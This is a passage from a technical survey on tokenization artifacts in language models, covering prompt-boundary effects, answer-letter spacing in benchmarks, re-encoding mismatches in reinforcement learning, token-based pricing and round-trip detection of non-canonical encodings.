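|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 68.1% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 25.1% |

More Chinese entries in the vocabulary don't necessarily help. The Hunyuan tokenizer has ten times as many as Llama 3's, but its rate is almost the same, at 24.9 percent.

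To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplied the beginning of the repetition. They cut this beginning at a word boundary (or after a punctuation mark, in code) that fell inside a token. For comparison, they moved the cut back to the nearest token boundary, which gave the model less text to start from. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in these shares of cases:

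| | Cut at a token boundary | Cut inside a token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% |

Across all the models, accuracy fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. In Chinese, the correct next token became more than a thousand times less likely on average.

Some of the wrong continuations would be acceptable in free writing, such as 于 instead of 在 in a Chinese example where both mean "in". Others were clearly wrong, such as a missing underscore in the Python name "__init__". The loss was smaller, but still large, when the task allowed more than one good answer. When Qwen3-32B translated English sentences into Chinese, its rate of matching the reference translation fell from 51 to 16 percent.

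These figures cover only prompts that end inside a token. With Qwen's tokenizer, about a fifth of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, so if prompts ended after randomly chosen words, accuracy on the repetition task would drop by roughly 16 points, averaged over all prompts.

Larger models were no better, and often worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more exactly how its tokenizer splits text, and so gives the expected letters a lower probability. By contrast, larger models are generally better at reading unusual encodings. Changes to decoding, such as token healing and byte-level sampling, can reduce or remove the problem, but the program that runs the model has to include them.

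### The space before an answer letter

The markers in a chat don't help if a test supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Many multiple-choice tests do this. They show a question with options A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:", and take whichever letter has the highest probability as the model's choice. The space before the letter can go on either side of the boundary:

| Prompt ends with | Token scored for D | ID in Llama 3.1 |
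|---|---|---|
| Answer:␣ | D | 35 |
| Answer: | ␣D | 423 |

The tokenizer would encode the space and letter in the finished line "Answer: D" as a single token, so ending the prompt with a space and scoring "D" alone creates a prompt-boundary problem. However, this method scores the same token that labels the option in the list, where each letter starts a line without a space before it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the two methods on 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. All 15 models scored higher when the space was part of the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 of them. The largest gain was 2.5 percentage points and the median was 0.7. These are some of the scores:

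| Model | Space in the prompt | Space with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43% | 57.77% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% |

Moving the space puts Qwen 2.5 72B in first place instead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The two Gemma models also swap places, while the other 11 models keep their ranks. Llama's original lead was only about 53 questions, so the result mainly shows that rankings based on small differences are unreliable.

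The differences of up to 11 percent mentioned in the abstract come from one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, on one of five additional datasets. The full results show a gap of 11.7 points on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, where the model scored 63.3 percent with the space in the prompt and 75.0 percent with the space in the letter's token. The paper's text instead attributes a gap of that size to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage.

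Most of these differences are tiny compared with the two-million-fold drop in GPT-2's proverb. The test compares only the four letters with one another, so a final space changes the answer only if it affects some letters more than others.

The best evidence that the tokens cause the difference comes from a test with numbered options. Llama 3.1's tokenizer never joins a space to a digit, so the space in "Answer: 1" is a separate token whether the prompt ends before or after it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21 percent in both cases. With lettered options, the difference persisted when the researchers shuffled the options, added five solved examples, or translated the questions into other languages. It shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

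Placing the space with the letter also usually made the models' confidence better matched to their accuracy. The average gap between the two fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points for Gemma 3 4B, but rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

*Mind the Gap* recommends tokenizing the space together with the answer letter. The model then receives the line in the encoding it was trained on. This is a better reason for the choice than higher scores alone, since a test should measure a model's ability, not maximize its score.

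When *Mind the Gap* appeared in 2025, researchers still handled the space before the answer letter in different ways. MMLU's creators kept it with the letter, but several later studies put it in the prompt. According to the paper, widely used evaluation programs also differ, and Hugging Face's Lighteval handles the space differently from one dataset to another.

A program that scores answers can encode the prompt and the answer separately or together. Suppose it encodes "Answer: D" as a whole, skips as many tokens as the prompt has when encoded alone, and scores the rest. The prompt "Answer:␣" has three tokens, Answer|:|␣, but the whole line also has three, Answer|:|␣D, so no token is left to score. The program has to move the space to the answer or encode the two parts separately, and separate encoding brings back the prompt-boundary problem.

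### The space that ends a word

The space at a word's other end causes a similar difficulty for word probabilities. As the earlier example of "car" and "carpet" showed, the usual method of multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens leaves out the space that ends the word. Oh and Schuler correct this by counting that space as part of the word:

corrected probability = usual probability × P(space after the word) / P(space before the word)

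P(space after the word) is the total probability, at the end of the word, of all vocabulary entries that begin with a space. The division removes the probability of the space before the word, which the correction already includes in the preceding word's probability.

Oh and Schuler use the example "I was a mat in France", where "matron" would be far more natural than "mat". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives ␣mat a probability of 0.1 percent after "I was a". After ␣mat, it gives "ron" 90 percent and all tokens that begin with a space a total of 5 percent, including 1 percent for ␣in. Suppose also that a space is certain to follow "a" and "in".

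| Word | Usual probability | Correction | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.1% | × 5% / 100% | 0.005% |
| in | 1% | × 100% / 5% | 20% |

Both methods give the two words together the same probability, 0.001 percent, but the correction divides it differently between them. The usual method gives "in" a low probability after "mat", although it is an ordinary word to find there, because the model assigns most of the probability to "ron". The usual method also makes "matron" (0.09 percent) less likely than "mat" (0.1 percent). After the correction, "matron" is about 18 times as likely as "mat", assuming that a space is nearly certain after "matron".

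The difference matters when researchers use these probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. In many such experiments, readers press a key to reveal the next word, so they already know where the current one ends. Oh and Schuler applied the correction to sentences in which a reader first takes "the room" as the object of "left" and then finds that it begins a new clause. GPT-2 assigns a high probability to a comma after "room", so when the comma is missing, the usual method lowers the probability of the next word, "turned". The correction lowers the probability of "room" instead. This change reduced the predicted delay on the two words after "turned", which suggests that language models underestimate this kind of reading difficulty by more than earlier studies had found.

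The correction makes the probabilities consistent but doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting reading times. In Oh and Schuler's tests on longer, natural texts, corrected probabilities predicted reading times less well. Another study found small improvements on the same two collections of reading data. Oh and Schuler attribute the different result to differences in the statistical models.

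Token boundaries can also make a string's probability too low. Xu and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 gives ␣processing a probability of 79 percent after "natural language", but gives ␣process|in, the encoding of "processin", only about 0.001 percent. Every text that continues with "processing" also continues with "processin", so the shorter string can't be less likely. Correcting for spaces doesn't fix this, because the missing probability is assigned to the token ␣processing.

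### Code with an extra space

Programmers can add spaces to code in many places without changing what it does. *TokDrift* tests whether models give equally good answers after such changes. In one example, a space after the dot turns ".factorial" into ". factorial", and the tokens change from .factor|ial to .|␣factorial. When a model translated the original program into another language, it defined a function as "comb" but later referred to it as "combin". It translated the version with the extra space correctly.

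The study applied 24 rewriting rules to Python and Java programs. Eighteen rules added spaces and six changed the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". Nine models from three families had to fix, describe or translate the programs, and the researchers ran tests to check the results.

When a rule changed a program, the model's result switched between correct and incorrect in 8.3 percent of cases for the spacing rules and 9.3 percent for the naming rules. The share of outputs that changed at all must be at least as high, since an output can change and remain correct. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate model, the result switched in 6.1 percent of cases overall.

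Average accuracy changed much less, because some results improved while others got worse. Each rule changed the average across the nine models by between −2.9 and +0.3 percentage points. The largest drop for a single model was 8.3 points, for Llama-3 8B on Java code with spaces added after operators.

*TokDrift* changes the text itself, unlike the experiments with alternative encodings of one string. The rewritten forms are also rarer in real code. In Java code on GitHub, "( )" with a space inside is 0.14 percent as common as "()". A model might therefore do worse because the style is unfamiliar, even if it handled the new tokens perfectly.

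Two results suggest that rarity isn't the whole explanation. A space between a closing parenthesis and a dot is even rarer, appearing 0.06 percent as often as the usual form, but it lowered average accuracy in Java by only 0.2 points. A space after a dot is more common, at 16 percent, yet lowered it by 1.2 points. The three largest models also switched more often when a change split names into different pieces. With the spacing rules, Llama-3 70B switched in 11.9 percent of these cases and 7.2 percent of the others. But programs with many names to split may also be longer or harder. A cleaner test would give the model the same text, ".factorial", in two encodings, .factor|ial and one other.

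### What a report should state

Two researchers can use the same model and questions and still get different scores because of a space. To make a score reproducible, a report should state:

- the exact characters at the end of the prompt, including spaces and newlines, and any text that the test places at the start of the model's reply
- the token IDs at the end of the prompt and those of every answer that the program compares
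- whether the program encodes the prompt and the answer together or separately, and which versions of the program and the tokenizer it uses
- whether solved examples in the prompt have the same spacing as the answer to be scored
- for word probabilities, whether the space counts with the word before it or the word after it
- for code, any formatting that the program applies before encoding.

For a multiple-choice test on Llama 3.1, one sentence can cover much of this: "The prompt ends with the colon, and the token scored for D is 423."

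## What happens when a model's output is encoded again

Programs usually store a model's output as text. If a later step needs token IDs, the tokenizer has to encode the text again, and it always returns the canonical encoding. If the model wrote "unbelievable" as un|bel|ievable but the tokenizer would use one token, re-encoding replaces three IDs with one, and the change isn't visible in the text. The new IDs don't accurately record how the model produced the text, and counting them can give the wrong number of steps, because a model runs once for every token it writes.

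### How often models write non-canonical sequences

A string's probability under a model is the sum of the probabilities of all its encodings. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) reports that in practice the canonical encoding accounts for nearly the whole sum. A model is therefore unlikely to depart from it at any given point, but the chance of at least one departure grows with the length of the output.

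Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, asked models to translate, correct or rephrase short Wikipedia passages, with 100 runs for each passage at temperature 1.0. In two open models, these shares of the outputs were non-canonical:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing in English | 0.2% | 0.7% |
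| Rephrasing in German | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Rephrasing in Turkish | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Correcting typos in English | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Correcting typos in Turkish | 26.8% | 33.4% |
| Translating into German | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| Translating into Turkish | 27.6% | 44.4% |

English has the lowest rates, probably because more of its words have their own token. Rates also vary by task. In the typo test, where the researchers replaced about one lower-case letter in ten, the English rates were more than ten times as high as for rephrasing. A misspelled word usually splits into small pieces, so a model may begin its correction with one of those pieces and end up spelling the word with different tokens than the tokenizer would use.

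Rephrasing an English passage is also the task most similar to Ayoobi and colleagues' word replacement, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the rephrased outputs contained a non-canonical sequence. The rates aren't directly comparable, because Ayoobi and colleagues used longer texts (news articles) and some different models. But few phantom edits can be non-canonical copies unless the instruction to replace a word makes non-canonical sequences far more common.

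Longer outputs are more likely to be non-canonical, and Chatzi and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. With the common types of tokenizer, once a sequence becomes non-canonical, it stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow. Pre-tokenization allows exceptions, such as the GPT-2 newlines in the first section. If every token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the canonical encoding, about 1 percent of 100-token outputs would be non-canonical, 10 percent of 1,000-token outputs and 63 percent of 10,000-token outputs.

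That calculation wrongly treats the departures as independent. In longer German translations by GPT-4o mini, once a word had appeared with a non-canonical split, the model used the same split for every later occurrence in 88 percent of cases. Non-canonical splits therefore cluster in fewer outputs than the calculation suggests, but an affected output can contain many of them.

A share of outputs says little about the share of tokens. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) counted both. They drew 2,048 outputs from each of four models in three settings, decoded them and encoded the text again. The settings were three-digit addition and the GSM8K mathematics problems, with and without chat formatting. These shares of the outputs came back with different IDs:

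| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

At most 0.08 percent of the tokens differed in any setting, and affected outputs had 2.6 differing tokens on average. The three Qwen models share a vocabulary, so the tokenizer alone can't explain why the smallest model's output differed from the tokenizer's encoding so much more often.

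Of the 274 places where the IDs changed, re-encoding merged tokens in 201 and split them in 8. In the other 65, it moved a boundary, as when H|AVING became HAV|ING. So when a model departs from the canonical encoding, it usually writes smaller pieces than the tokenizer would.

Sampling settings probably affect these rates a good deal. Llama 3.1 8B wrote non-canonical sequences in 4.2 percent of its answers to English mathematics problems in Chatzi and colleagues' tests, but in at most 0.24 percent of its GSM8K answers in Dong and Qin's. Dong and Qin sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, which excludes many of the unlikely tokens that first make a sequence non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues apparently sampled from the full distribution. Dong and Qin also stopped each answer at 200 tokens.

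A commenter on an online forum reported a higher rate, with 0 to 5 percent of tokens non-canonical, depending on the context. They found almost none for English prompts and lower rates in larger models. They had not yet written up the tests, and another commenter had not seen the rate fall with model size.

### Training on tokens the model never wrote

Re-encoding matters most in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, each recorded as a rollout, and a program scores them. The trainer, which is the program that adjusts the model, then makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely.

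Dong and Qin give the example of a model that writes "The" as two tokens, "T" and "he". If the trainer receives only the text, the tokenizer encodes the word as the single token "The", and the trainer changes the probability of a token the model never sampled. The score is still correct because it depends only on the text.

The mismatch also affects later tokens. In an example from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a model generates ␣Ski|nny and the tokenizer re-encodes it as ␣Skinny. The model calculated the probability of each later token with the word as two tokens, but the trainer calculates it with the word as one. The two probabilities can differ even for tokens whose IDs haven't changed, because models are only partly invariant to how the preceding text is tokenized.

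Many training methods work best on-policy, meaning on rollouts written by the model being trained. If the model has changed slightly since writing them, the trainer can compensate by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of the widely used model-running program vLLM, argues that these weights can't correct for re-encoding. For example, the two probabilities for the tokens "T" and "he" can't be paired with the one probability for the single token "The". If the trainer instead calculated both the old and new probabilities from the re-encoded text, the ratios would look normal and the mismatch would go unnoticed.

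The problem became more pressing with agents, which are programs that let a model use tools over many turns. When a model writes a single answer, the trainer can usually get the IDs directly from the program that runs the model. Agents normally go through a chat interface. According to *Polar* (2026), instead of the IDs, such an interface may return plain text, tool calls as structured data, or reasoning in a separate field.

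Between turns, the agent's program checks the response for tool calls, and the tokenizer encodes the extended conversation again. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) notes that this round trip usually returns the same tokens, which makes the exceptions easy to miss. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) says the trainer should evaluate exactly the tokens that the model read and wrote, and systems such as *ProRL Agent* (2026) do this by keeping the token IDs from the start.

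### Pruned reasoning and rewritten tool calls

In multi-turn agents, the trainer's tokens can also differ from the model's because the text itself has changed. Before each turn, a chat template combines the earlier messages into one prompt, and the new prompt may not repeat the old one exactly.

Some templates delete the model's earlier reasoning. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this in an agent that operates a computer's command line for 300 turns or more. The template removes any reasoning that came before the last user message. The agent's program presents each command-line result as a user message, so the prompt loses the earlier reasoning at every turn. A trainer that uses only the final prompt would then evaluate the model's actions without the reasoning that led to them.

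Tool calls can also change, because a program converts the model's call into structured data and the template later writes it out as text again. In NVIDIA's example, the model writes a request for the weather in San Francisco on one line, and the template writes it back on eight. According to vLLM, the conversion may also correct formatting errors in a call, so the trainer doesn't receive the mistake and can't train the model to avoid it.

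Comparing the stored text with the original output would reveal both kinds of change, but it can't reveal a re-encoded T|he, because the text stays the same. Dong and Qin built small test cases to see how far the causes overlap. Applying a chat template again changed the text in 4 of 6 cases, and writing out a tool call again changed it in all 9. The IDs never changed while the text stayed the same.

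Token IDs can also change, even if the text doesn't, where a tool's output joins the model's text. Dong and Qin tested this on GSM8K solutions that contain calculator results, where the model writes up to the equals sign and the calculator supplies the number. Encoding the whole solution at once changed the tokens at only 19 of 8,564 boundaries. Each time, the equals sign had merged with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

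It is hard to tell from the developers' accounts how much damage these mismatches do in working systems. NVIDIA warns that excessive mismatch typically makes training runs crash, and vLLM's developers attribute unstable training to re-encoding, but neither reports an experiment that isolates the cause. *T1* reports that the difference between the log-probabilities calculated in generation and in training fell from 0.021 to 0.013 after its developers kept the sampled tokens. But they also made the trainer reuse the model's choice of experts (the parts of the network that process a given token), so the drop reflects both changes.

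### How far re-encoding moves an update

Dong and Qin isolated the effect by changing only the encoding of the rollouts. Their experiment compares training updates, meaning the changes that training makes to a model's parameters:

1. They took a batch of eight rollouts and calculated the update from the tokens as the model had sampled them.
2. They split some of those tokens in two without changing the text, returned to the same starting model, and calculated the update again.
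3. They calculated a third update from the same starting model, using a different batch of rollouts.

They then measured how far the second and third updates lay from the first, dividing each distance by the average length of the two updates so that step size didn't matter. The result is a ratio:

R = distance caused by splitting tokens / distance caused by changing the batch

R would be 0 if splitting had no effect, and 1 if splitting changed the update as much as using entirely different training examples would.

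Splitting one random token in each rollout, or about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556 for Qwen2.5-0.5B on three-digit addition. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so the splits fell only in the words around the answer. The split turned the update by roughly 40 degrees, while a new batch turned it by about 70. Two batches of eight rollouts therefore already produce very different updates, which means R measures the effect of re-encoding relative to a large change.

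R rose from 0.475 when 3 percent of tokens were split to 0.945 when about a third were. It also rose in the other three models. With a third of the tokens split, R slightly exceeded 1 in both Qwen3 models and reached 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. Splitting the earliest possible token in each rollout moved the update 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. More of the text follows an early split, but this didn't fully account for the difference.

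Most of these tests involved training only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. When Dong and Qin trained the whole model, R fell from an average of 0.764 to 0.511 over the same range of splits.

These displacements partly agreed in direction, whereas random ones would largely cancel out over many batches. On a scale where 0 means no shared direction and 1 means identical displacements, they scored 0.145 when a third of the tokens were split and 0.037 when each rollout had one random split. Changes of batch scored about 0.01.

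Even a weak shared direction could matter for the large batches developers normally use. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the random differences between batches but not the shared part of the displacement, so R should grow with batch size. Dong and Qin predict that, with one random split in each rollout, R would double at about 650 rollouts per batch, but they haven't tested this.

Dong and Qin prove that, in a very simple model, a trainer can't remove the effect by giving the tokens different weights. The model has four possible strings, aa, ab, ba and bb. Suppose bb is three times as likely as ba and the trainer rewards ab.

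If each string is one token, raising the score of ab lowers the scores of aa, ba and bb in proportion to their probabilities. The score of bb falls more than that of ba, so bb is no longer three times as likely as ba. If each letter is a token, the update changes only the probabilities for the first letter and for the letter after an a. The probabilities after a b stay the same, so bb is still three times as likely as ba. No weights can make the two results agree unless the update is zero.

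The proof assumes a separate table of probabilities for each encoding, but a real network uses the same parameters for both, so the evidence for networks is experimental. Dong and Qin tried five training objectives that weight tokens differently, and a substantial displacement remained with all of them.

### Sensitivity and cost

An R of 0.556 shows that an update is sensitive to re-encoding, but not that re-encoding harms training. Any harm also depends on how many tokens change in practice and whether the displaced updates produce a worse model.

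The experiment changed one token in 25, about 50 times the highest rate Dong and Qin's audit found for real re-encoding. At the audit's highest rate, about a third of batches with eight rollouts would contain a changed token. In every setting without Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 3 percent of batches or fewer would contain one. Batches with no changed token would produce exactly the same update with or without re-encoding.

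The experiment also mostly replaced canonical tokens with smaller pieces, while a trainer that re-encodes text mostly does the reverse. Training on the canonical form of a rewarded answer may do little harm, since it makes the model more likely to generate canonical tokens. After a bad answer, however, the trainer lowers the probability of a canonical token that the model never used. Dong and Qin couldn't test merging at comparable rates because their rollouts contained too few places where pieces could be merged.

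An experiment with 18 pairs of models trained on GSM8K tested whether the displacement affects accuracy. Both models in a pair used the same fixed set of rollouts, one with the sampled tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens was more accurate in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero.

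Dong and Qin decided in advance to exclude any pair in which the model trained on the sampled tokens scored below 10 percent. This rule removes two pairs, both won by the other model, and raises the average lead to 2.9 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 4.6, which excludes zero. Because the rule drops only pairs in which the model trained on the sampled tokens did badly, the result for all 18 pairs is fairer, and Dong and Qin report it first.

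Accuracy also varied widely between training runs by chance. In 16 further pairs of runs that used the same tokens and differed only in the order of the examples, the gap in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

Even a rate of one token in ten, more than 100 times the highest in the audit, had no clear effect on average accuracy. Re-encoding probably does little harm to short English answers. It could do more for agents that write tens of thousands of tokens, or in languages such as Turkish, where Chatzi and colleagues found far more non-canonical outputs. Pruning reasoning and rewriting tool calls could also do more harm, because they can happen at every turn and change the text as well as the tokens.

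### Different prices for the same text

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so a non-canonical output can change the bill. Chatzi and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B several times for a German translation of a sentence about the Acari River in Brazil. Two of the translations had identical text, but one had 26 tokens and the other 28, because the model had split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the 28-token version would cost 7.7 percent more.

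They looked for such pairs in seven models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In German, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced identical texts with different token counts in at least one of the three tasks. The version of a text with the most tokens cost up to 15 percent more than the version with the fewest. Several of the commercial services disclose only the number of tokens, so the comparison misses identical texts that were split differently into the same number of tokens.

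For at least 7 percent of the Turkish and Swahili prompts, GPT-5 mini produced identical texts at different prices. But the researchers ran each prompt 100 times, and a customer who sends it once or twice would see a difference much less often. The average effect on a bill is also modest. Qwen's German translations were non-canonical in 17.6 percent of cases, and if each of these had cost 7.7 percent more, the total would have risen by about 1.4 percent. The difference doesn't necessarily average out in longer texts, because a model tends to repeat an unusual split each time the word appears.

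A customer who checks the bill by encoding the text again may wrongly suspect an error. The tokenizer might return 26 tokens for a text that the model wrote with 28, and an honest provider would charge for 28. Chatzi and colleagues also cite research showing that a dishonest provider could report a longer encoding than the model produced, and a customer who receives only the text couldn't disprove it. Charging by the character would remove both problems, but the provider's profit would then vary from token to token, which Chatzi and colleagues think may discourage companies from charging this way.

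## How to detect the artifacts

Most of these artifacts are visible only in the token IDs that the model wrote, so a program that looks for them needs a record of those IDs and the model's own tokenizer. The round-trip test then takes three steps:

1. Decode the output IDs to bytes.
2. Encode those bytes.
3. Compare the new IDs with the original ones. If all of them match, the output is canonical.

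Vieira and colleagues prove that this test is always right for an exact tokenizer. If the tokenizer produced the sequence from some string, decoding returns that string and encoding it returns the same sequence, so it passes the test. Conversely, a sequence that is unchanged after decoding and re-encoding is the tokenizer's encoding of its own text, so it is canonical by definition.

Detecting these artifacts requires the tokenizer, because the model's probabilities don't reliably identify the canonical encoding. For one Wikipedia passage, GPT-2 gave the canonical encoding only 2.7 percent of the probability and gave three other encodings of the same text higher probabilities.

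Looking for neighbouring tokens whose joined text is also in the vocabulary, such as T|he, is another unreliable shortcut. Dong and Qin's test of it flagged 1,135 sampled rollouts, but only 168 of those changed when encoded again, and it missed 51 others that did change. The check can flag unchanged rollouts because the tokenizer's merge order may never join such a pair. It can also miss a moved boundary, such as H|AVING for HAV|ING, which contains no such pair.

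### Testing one token at a time

A program that monitors a model while it writes would have to repeat the round trip after every token. Vieira and colleagues' incremental test instead checks only the newest token and the one before it. This is enough because a byte-pair sequence without pre-tokenization is canonical exactly when every neighbouring pair of tokens is. A pair fails only if some merge would have joined letters across its boundary, and the test can find such a merge from how the two tokens were built.

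Under the five made-up rules from the first section, the pair Th|ing is non-canonical. Rule 4 builds "Th" from "T" and "h", so the pieces that end at the boundary are "Th" and "h". The pieces that begin there are "ing", "in" and "i". Rule 3 joins "h" to "ing" and comes before rule 4, so the tokenizer would have used the "h" before it could build "Th".

In T|hing, only rule 4, which joins T to h, could join pieces across the boundary. But rule 3 has already put the h inside "hing", so the pair is canonical. When a rule matches in two overlapping places, the tokenizer applies it to the leftmost one. With a rule that joins a to a, it therefore encodes "aaa" as aa|a, and the test has to reject a|aa.

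Checking token pairs as they come up is more practical than listing them all in advance. GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens form about 2.5 billion pairs, and nearly all of them are allowed.

The test assumes that every vocabulary entry encodes to itself. Llama 3 is an exception, according to Hayase and colleagues. Its vocabulary has entries that the merge rules can't produce, and the tokenizer outputs them through a setting that skips merging when a whole chunk is in the vocabulary. A program that applies only the merge rules can give wrong results for these tokens.

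A similar check can measure how likely a model is to leave the canonical encoding, even if it doesn't do so in a particular run. Hayase and colleagues removed the non-canonical tokens at each step and measured how much better OLMo2 predicted text. The gain was 0.00029 nats per byte for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.00021 for the 7-billion-parameter model. At four bytes per token, this means roughly 0.1 percent of the probability at each step had gone to non-canonical tokens.

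### Why pre-tokenization can delay the answer

Every prefix of a canonical sequence is also canonical, because all of its pairs appear in the full sequence. No later token can repair a non-canonical pair, so a program could report an error as soon as such a pair appears.

Most pre-tokenizers in use break this rule. Hayase and colleagues give an example from OLMo2, whose vocabulary has one token for a single space (ID 220) and another for two spaces (ID 256). The sequence 220, 220 is non-canonical by itself, because the tokenizer encodes two spaces as 256. But the sequence 220, 220, 15, which adds the digit 0 (ID 15), is canonical.

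The cause is a rule that ends a run of spaces one space early so that the last space can join the next word. *Faster Superword Tokenization* also describes this rule for GPT-4o. If a number comes next, the last space can't join it and stays separate. Contractions cause similar problems because the splitting rule recognizes 've but not 'v. Grouping digits from the right also causes such problems.

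A monitoring program therefore has to wait until later text can no longer change the tokens it is checking. In *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time*, Dalirrooyfard and Ye (2026) call the tokens that are already certain the "stable prefix". They prove that finding the longest stable prefix at every moment is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every tokenizer. The task takes nearly linear time if the program may lag by an amount that depends on the tokenizer but not on the length of the text. Hayase and colleagues instead track every possible split until the text rules it out.

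The program also needs the tokenizer's exact splitting rule, including its oddities. GPT-2's rule normally separates a possessive 's from the word before it, but in "Inc.'s" it groups the full stop with the apostrophe and leaves the s alone. For a finished output, decoding the tokens and re-encoding the text with the original tokenizer handles all these cases.

### Naming the kind of change

The round trip finds non-canonical outputs, but it doesn't explain why a copied word has different IDs from the original. The following procedure does:

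1. Write out the bytes of every token in the input and the output, and mark the position of each token boundary. Count from the start of the word, so that a boundary directly before its first letter is at 0 and one before a preceding space is at −1.
2. Compare the bytes of the two words. If they differ, the model has changed the visible word, and the procedure ends.
3. Compare the characters directly before and after the word.
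4. Encode each complete text again and check whether the tokens around the word stay the same.
5. List the boundaries that occur on only one side, and note whether any of them touches a space.

If the input's tokens change in step 4, the program that assembled the prompt has already produced a non-canonical encoding, and the comparison should start again from a corrected prompt. Otherwise, the output falls into one of four groups:

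| Neighbouring characters | Output tokens when encoded again | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Ordinary copy |
| Different | Same | Context variant |
| Same | Different | Non-canonical copy |
| Different | Different | Non-canonical copy in a new context |

Step 5 then shows which kind of non-canonical copy it is. An extra boundary between a space and the word after it indicates a detached space, while an extra or moved boundary between letters indicates intra-word resegmentation. Both can occur in the same copy.

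The table below shows the procedure applied to three words from Ayoobi and colleagues. The second row assumes that the brackets are present on both sides and that "unbelievable" has a single token without a leading space. "HIV" has two rows because its result depends on the tokenizer.

| Input | Output | Input boundaries | Output boundaries | Output encoded again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
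| ␣February | [ + February + ] | −1, 8 | 0, 8 | February | Context variant |
| [ + unbelievable + ] | [ + un + bel + ievable + ] | 0, 12 | 0, 2, 5, 12 | unbelievable | Resegmentation |
| ␣HIV | [ + H + IV + ] | −1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | H + IV | Context variant |
| ␣HIV | [ + H + IV + ] | −1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | HIV | Resegmentation in a new context |

"February" has new IDs only because a bracket replaced the space before it. "Unbelievable" is split even though the text is the same and the tokenizer would have used one token.

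The two "HIV" rows have the same input and output, but only one is correct. If the vocabulary has a token for "HIV" with a leading space but not without one, the tokenizer may itself produce H|IV after a bracket.

Step 4 has to use the complete text. Encoding "HIV" alone would leave out the bracket, and a tokenizer that adds a dummy prefix would encode the word as if it followed a space. If the output directly continues a prompt, the text should include the prompt too. Dong and Qin checked this by encoding each prompt and answer together, and found no difference that crossed into the prompt.

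A context variant can still be a mistake in the text, as in "inFebruary". Step 3 finds this error because the character before the word has changed from a space to a letter.

### False alarms

Some differences come from the software that decodes or encodes the text. A useful first check is to encode the decoded text, decode the result, and compare the bytes with those of the original output. If the bytes differ, something other than the choice of tokens has changed. The usual causes are these:

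- **Clean-up of spaces.** Some decoders tidy the text, for example by removing a space before a comma. The encoder then receives a different string from the one the model wrote. Dong and Qin switched this option off when checking that two encodings had the same text.
- **Unicode normalisation.** An accented letter such as é can be one Unicode character or an e followed by a separate accent. Some tokenizers convert such variants to a single form before encoding, so the IDs change although the letter looks the same.
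- **Special tokens.** A model can spell out the name of a special token, such as an end-of-text marker, in ordinary tokens. An encoder that recognizes the name replaces them with the special token itself. Some tokenizers also match certain plain strings whole before any merging, and the test has to use the same list.
- **Characters cut between tokens.** The hugging-face emoji takes four bytes in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes. If an output stops after the third, many decoders substitute a replacement character without reporting an error.

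Detecting a cut emoji requires comparing the original bytes, because decoded text shows the same replacement character on both sides of the comparison. The popular libraries accept and return only text strings, so Vieira and colleagues wrote their own version of byte-pair encoding.

In an audit of 24,576 rollouts, Dong and Qin set aside six false alarms, three that ended inside a character and three that spelled out a special token. The remaining differences affected 219 rollouts. Six is small compared with 219, but these false alarms would have been a large share of the results for the models that almost never left the canonical encoding.

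Outputs cut off at a length limit can also cause false alarms. If an OLMo2 output ends after two single-space tokens, the round-trip check fails, even though a following digit could have made the sequence canonical. Leaving out the last few tokens of a truncated output is safer if later text could have changed their canonical tokenization.

### Measuring whether the encoding affects the answer

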